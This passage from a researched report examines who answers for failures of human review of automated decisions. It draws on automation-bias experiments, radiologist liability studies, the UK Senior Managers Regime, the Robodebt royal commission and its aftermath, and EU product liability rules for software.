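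| Reviewers suspect an error but accept the recommendation | Authority | Manager who controls approvals and targets | Remove the extra approval, or change the target |
| Reviewers miss errors with the evidence in view and plenty of time | Attention, skill or independence from the software | Programme manager | Change the training or the order of work, or stop relying on review for these errors |

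Suppose the evidence for 30 of the 50 seeded errors is in the main file, and reviewers catch 27 of those errors. The other 20 depend on medical certificates in a folder that most reviewers cannot open, and reviewers catch three. The overall score is still 30 out of 50, but reporting only that reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors would be misleading. The auditor could write: "Reviewers caught 27 of 30 errors when they could see the evidence and 3 of 20 when it was in the medical folder. The programme manager controls access to that folder and should open it to all reviewers by 1 March. Until then, nobody should stop a payment on medical grounds without first calling the claimant."

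The finding should also set a date for a second test, with new errors so that reviewers cannot pass by remembering the old ones. If they have access to the folder by then and still miss most of the certificates, the auditor was wrong to name access as the missing condition, or at least as the only one.

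## Who should bear the consequences when the check fails

Managers can easily ignore an audit finding that names them and sets a deadline if they face no consequences for doing so. Organisations can also impose consequences on the reviewer who missed the error, usually because they believe people check more carefully when they have to answer for their work. Experiments partly support this belief.

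### Whether accountability makes people more careful

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simulated flight task in which 80 students steered a symbol, followed a map and watched gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that signaled when to respond. The aid gave no signal for six of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong, but they still followed an average of about four of the six.

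The same research group proposed accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). In a larger test in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors, but those accountable only for something else, such as how fast they responded, did not. A benefits office that holds reviewers accountable for the number of files they finish should therefore not expect them to catch more errors.

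Professional pilots responded differently. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins cites a 2017 experiment that also found better performance, but notes that there is little research on accountability in jobs that involve automation.

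In a 1999 review of the wider research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know about it before they decide, do not know which answer their audience wants, and believe that the audience cares about accuracy. People who know what their audience wants tend to provide it, and benefits reviewers know what their manager wants when the manager has a savings target.

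### How punishment can teach deference

Radiologists have a similar reason to agree with software. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9 per cent of the mock jurors judged against the radiologist, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from AZmed, which sells such software. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that a radiologist who misses something an AI correctly found could be in a worse legal position than one who misses it without using AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable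 if the AI had made the same mistake.

A radiologist who mainly wanted to avoid being sued could conclude that a mistake is less risky if the AI made it too. The jurors' reaction is not unreasonable, though, because an AI alert is a reason to look again, and a radiologist who dismisses one has ignored a warning that other radiologists never received. The strength of that warning depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Jurors were less severe when they learned the AI's error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. An organisation that never measures its software's error rate therefore deprives its reviewers of a defence.

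Bernstein's team published a second experiment in 2026, with nearly 300 mock jurors, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. When a radiologist had reviewed a scan once and missed a brain bleed, nearly 75 per cent of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The mistake and the harm to the patient were the same, so jurors were giving credit for the extra effort.

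AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict the results of real trials. In the study, the second look made the radiologist seem more careful even though it didn't catch the bleed, so a hospital might adopt the practice for legal protection without checking whether it helps patients.

### Judging the process or the outcome

A reviewer can be judged by outcome, meaning whether the decision turned out to be right, or by process, meaning whether the reviewer looked for the relevant evidence and drew a reasonable conclusion from it. A careful reviewer can do badly when judged by outcome. Suppose a benefits reviewer, knowing that the office considers a wrongful stop 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment, rejects 100 recommendations to stop benefits that each have a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. The software will be right about 60 times, so a manager who looked only at outcomes would think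 the reviewer was usually wrong to disagree. But if a wrongful payment counts as one unit of harm, rejecting all 100 did about 60 units, while accepting them would have done about 96.

Judging people on process also has a weakness, because they can go through the motions. In a ten-month tournament that Welton Chang and colleagues reported on in 2017, more than 1,000 people forecast world events. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for how they reasoned, although the second group shared knowledge better. But the forecasters made many predictions and found out what happened, so luck had time to even out, which it can't do when a complaint against a benefits reviewer concerns one file, as it usually does.

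It makes sense to judge individual reviewers on their process and the whole team on its outcomes, since seeded errors and blind re-decisions provide enough cases at that level. The manager who sets the workload and controls access to records should answer for the team's catch rate.

### Where the consequences can fall

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose 40 of the 80 wrong stops that reviewers fail to catch each week involve missing medical certificates, and each costs the claimant €500 in late rent and borrowing. Claimants then lose €20,000 a week. If the vendor could add the certificates to its software for €200,000, the change would pay for itself in ten weeks. But as long as claimants bear the loss, neither the vendor nor the office saves anything by making the change.

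Making the reviewer pay would not help, because the reviewer cannot change the software and could not afford to compensate 40 people a week. Discipline still makes sense for a reviewer who approves files without opening them.

A senior manager can hire staff, change targets and pause the system, and cannot pass the loss of a bonus or a career on to the organisation. The deployer can compensate claimants and bargain with the provider, but if it is a public body, the money comes from taxpayers, and the officials responsible may have left. The provider can correct a fault for every customer at once, but it doesn't control how much time each customer gives its reviewers. Several of these parties can bear consequences at once.

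### Named executives in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The government responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators approve the people in the most senior posts, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager, but only if it proves that he or she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in the post.

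The regime can apply to bought-in technology, as a failed computer project at TSB Bank shows. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' records to a new platform run by Sabis, a company in the same group, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its supplier properly, including checking whether the supplier was ready. A manager who relied on a vendor's assurances when buying benefits software would be in a similar position.

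Evidence on the regime's wider effects is weaker. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. The firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey did not measure whether customers suffered fewer failures. Penalties against senior managers have also been rare.

The benefits office could copy the statement of responsibilities fairly easily. Its version would have to list powers as well as duties, such as the power to change the threshold or hire reviewers. Without those powers, the named executive would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

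### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government raised debts against current and former welfare recipients through a scheme known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme came about. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) includes her overview of the findings.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt took the earnings employers had reported to the tax office and spread them evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often a whole year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half, when she correctly reported earning nothing. Averaging would assign her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned, the system would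 calculate a debt of A$500 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$6,500, even though she owed nothing.

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years, and its compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required details from employers. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the discrepancy online. If the department did not receive and accept other information, the system averaged the income, raised a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

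The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters to save staff time. Its 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

Employees had warned about the scheme. Macdonald (2023) writes in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 about proposing it without testing. In 2016 Colleen Taylor, a frontline compliance worker, told her superiors that the scheme was inaccurate and would harm vulnerable people, but she had no power to stop it. The Department of Social Services announced her later national honour in *Robodebt hero awarded King’s Birthday honour*.

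Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had also advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, received a misleading explanation of the legal advice, and reported that the system's rules met the legal requirements. Tribunal members set aside some individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department dealt with those cases but kept averaging in the others.

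The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful. Taxpayers fund all the payments that followed. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action in 2020, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

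### What happened to the people in charge of Robodebt

Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She and others referred 16 current and former public servants for disciplinary investigation. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 of them had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times, most often by failing to act with care and diligence or to uphold the service's values. Four of the 12 were still employees, and their penalties ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions.

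The law allowed no penalty for people who had left the public service. They only have to disclose the finding if asked when they apply for public service work in the next five years. In a number of cases, the Australian Public Service Commission thought dismissal might well have been the right penalty if the person had still been employed. Two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches, according to ACOSS, which represents community services. Parliament amended the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commission can investigate former agency heads, but the amendment did not let it punish them.

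Holmes also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 the commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials in the other department while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official in that department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence, and key admissions in its own investigation could not be used in a criminal court.

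The agency cleared Morrison for reasons any overloaded reviewer would recognize. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. The cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and its members relied on short summaries. The agency concluded that a minister is ultimately responsible for a submission but not necessarily at fault for not rechecking the work of departmental experts.

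This seems a fair judgement about personal blame. It also means the people who gave Robodebt its final approval had neither the information nor the time to check it. The agency thought that competent, independent legal advice would very likely have prevented cabinet from approving the scheme without a change in the law. That supports Green's argument for demanding evidence before an agency uses a system.

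Senior officials who made a similar excuse had less success. Many told the disciplinary inquiry they had been too busy to pay enough attention to the scheme's risks. The Australian Public Service Commission replied that leaders can delegate tasks but remain accountable for them, and can set priorities so that staff have time to be careful. Those leaders had more control over the workload than a benefits reviewer does. The commission also noticed that officials often cited having followed the rules as proof they had behaved ethically, which is the main danger of judging people only on process.

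The government accepted all of Holmes's recommendations at least in principle, according to the Australian Government's *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*. By February 2026 it had implemented her recommendations on legal advice in cabinet proposals and on helping the Ombudsman. It has been slower on the general legal framework for automated decisions that she asked it to consider. A public consultation ended in January 2025, but by November 2026 there was still no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and guarantee a right of review. The House of Representatives is still considering it.

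Software determines how much home care older Australians receive. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, reported that the software often underestimates people's needs and that the staff who carry out the assessments are not allowed to correct a wrong result.

### What a claimant must prove in the EU

Fines and demotions do not compensate anyone, so a person harmed by software may need to sue someone who can pay. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the previous rules. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The provider of an AI system counts as its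 manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

A claimant can seldom examine the software herself. WH Partners' *Defective By Design* (2026) explains that if she presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose it, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In the Horizon prosecutions, by contrast, English courts presumed that the computer had worked.

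Human approval does not by itself free the provider from liability. If a defect and another person's conduct both contributed to the damage, the provider still owes the claimant full compensation. This applies even if the other person was a hacker, so it should also apply if a doctor approved a dangerous dose that defective software recommended. The provider might argue that its product was reasonably safe when a competent doctor used it as instructed, or that the doctor's independent decision was the real cause. Courts have not yet decided how far the new rules allow these arguments.

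The directive would do little for most of the benefits office's claimants. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The woman with the missing certificate might have a claim against the vendor if wrongly stopping her payments made her ill, but not for the missed payments. A rejected job applicant would likewise have no claim under the directive for lost pay or discrimination alone.

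According to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?*, a deployer is not normally liable under the directive, although one that substantially modifies the software can count as its manufacturer. Other claims against deployers mostly depend on national law, which often requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025.

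In a claim based on fault, either side could use the human approval as evidence. The benefits office might present its reviewers as proof that it took care. The claimant could reply that the office gave them 4.5 minutes per file and no access to medical certificates. Blaming the reviewer would not necessarily help the office, because employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work.

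Under the GDPR, people can also claim compensation, including for distress, from an organisation that harms them by breaking the regulation. A review protects the deployer from a claim under Article 22 if it is meaningful rather than token. A regulator can also fine the deployer, as happened to Uber.

Governments have to pass national laws to put the Product Liability Directive into effect, and many have left this late. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Where the national law is late, a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether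 to extend the country's strict liability rules to software and AI.
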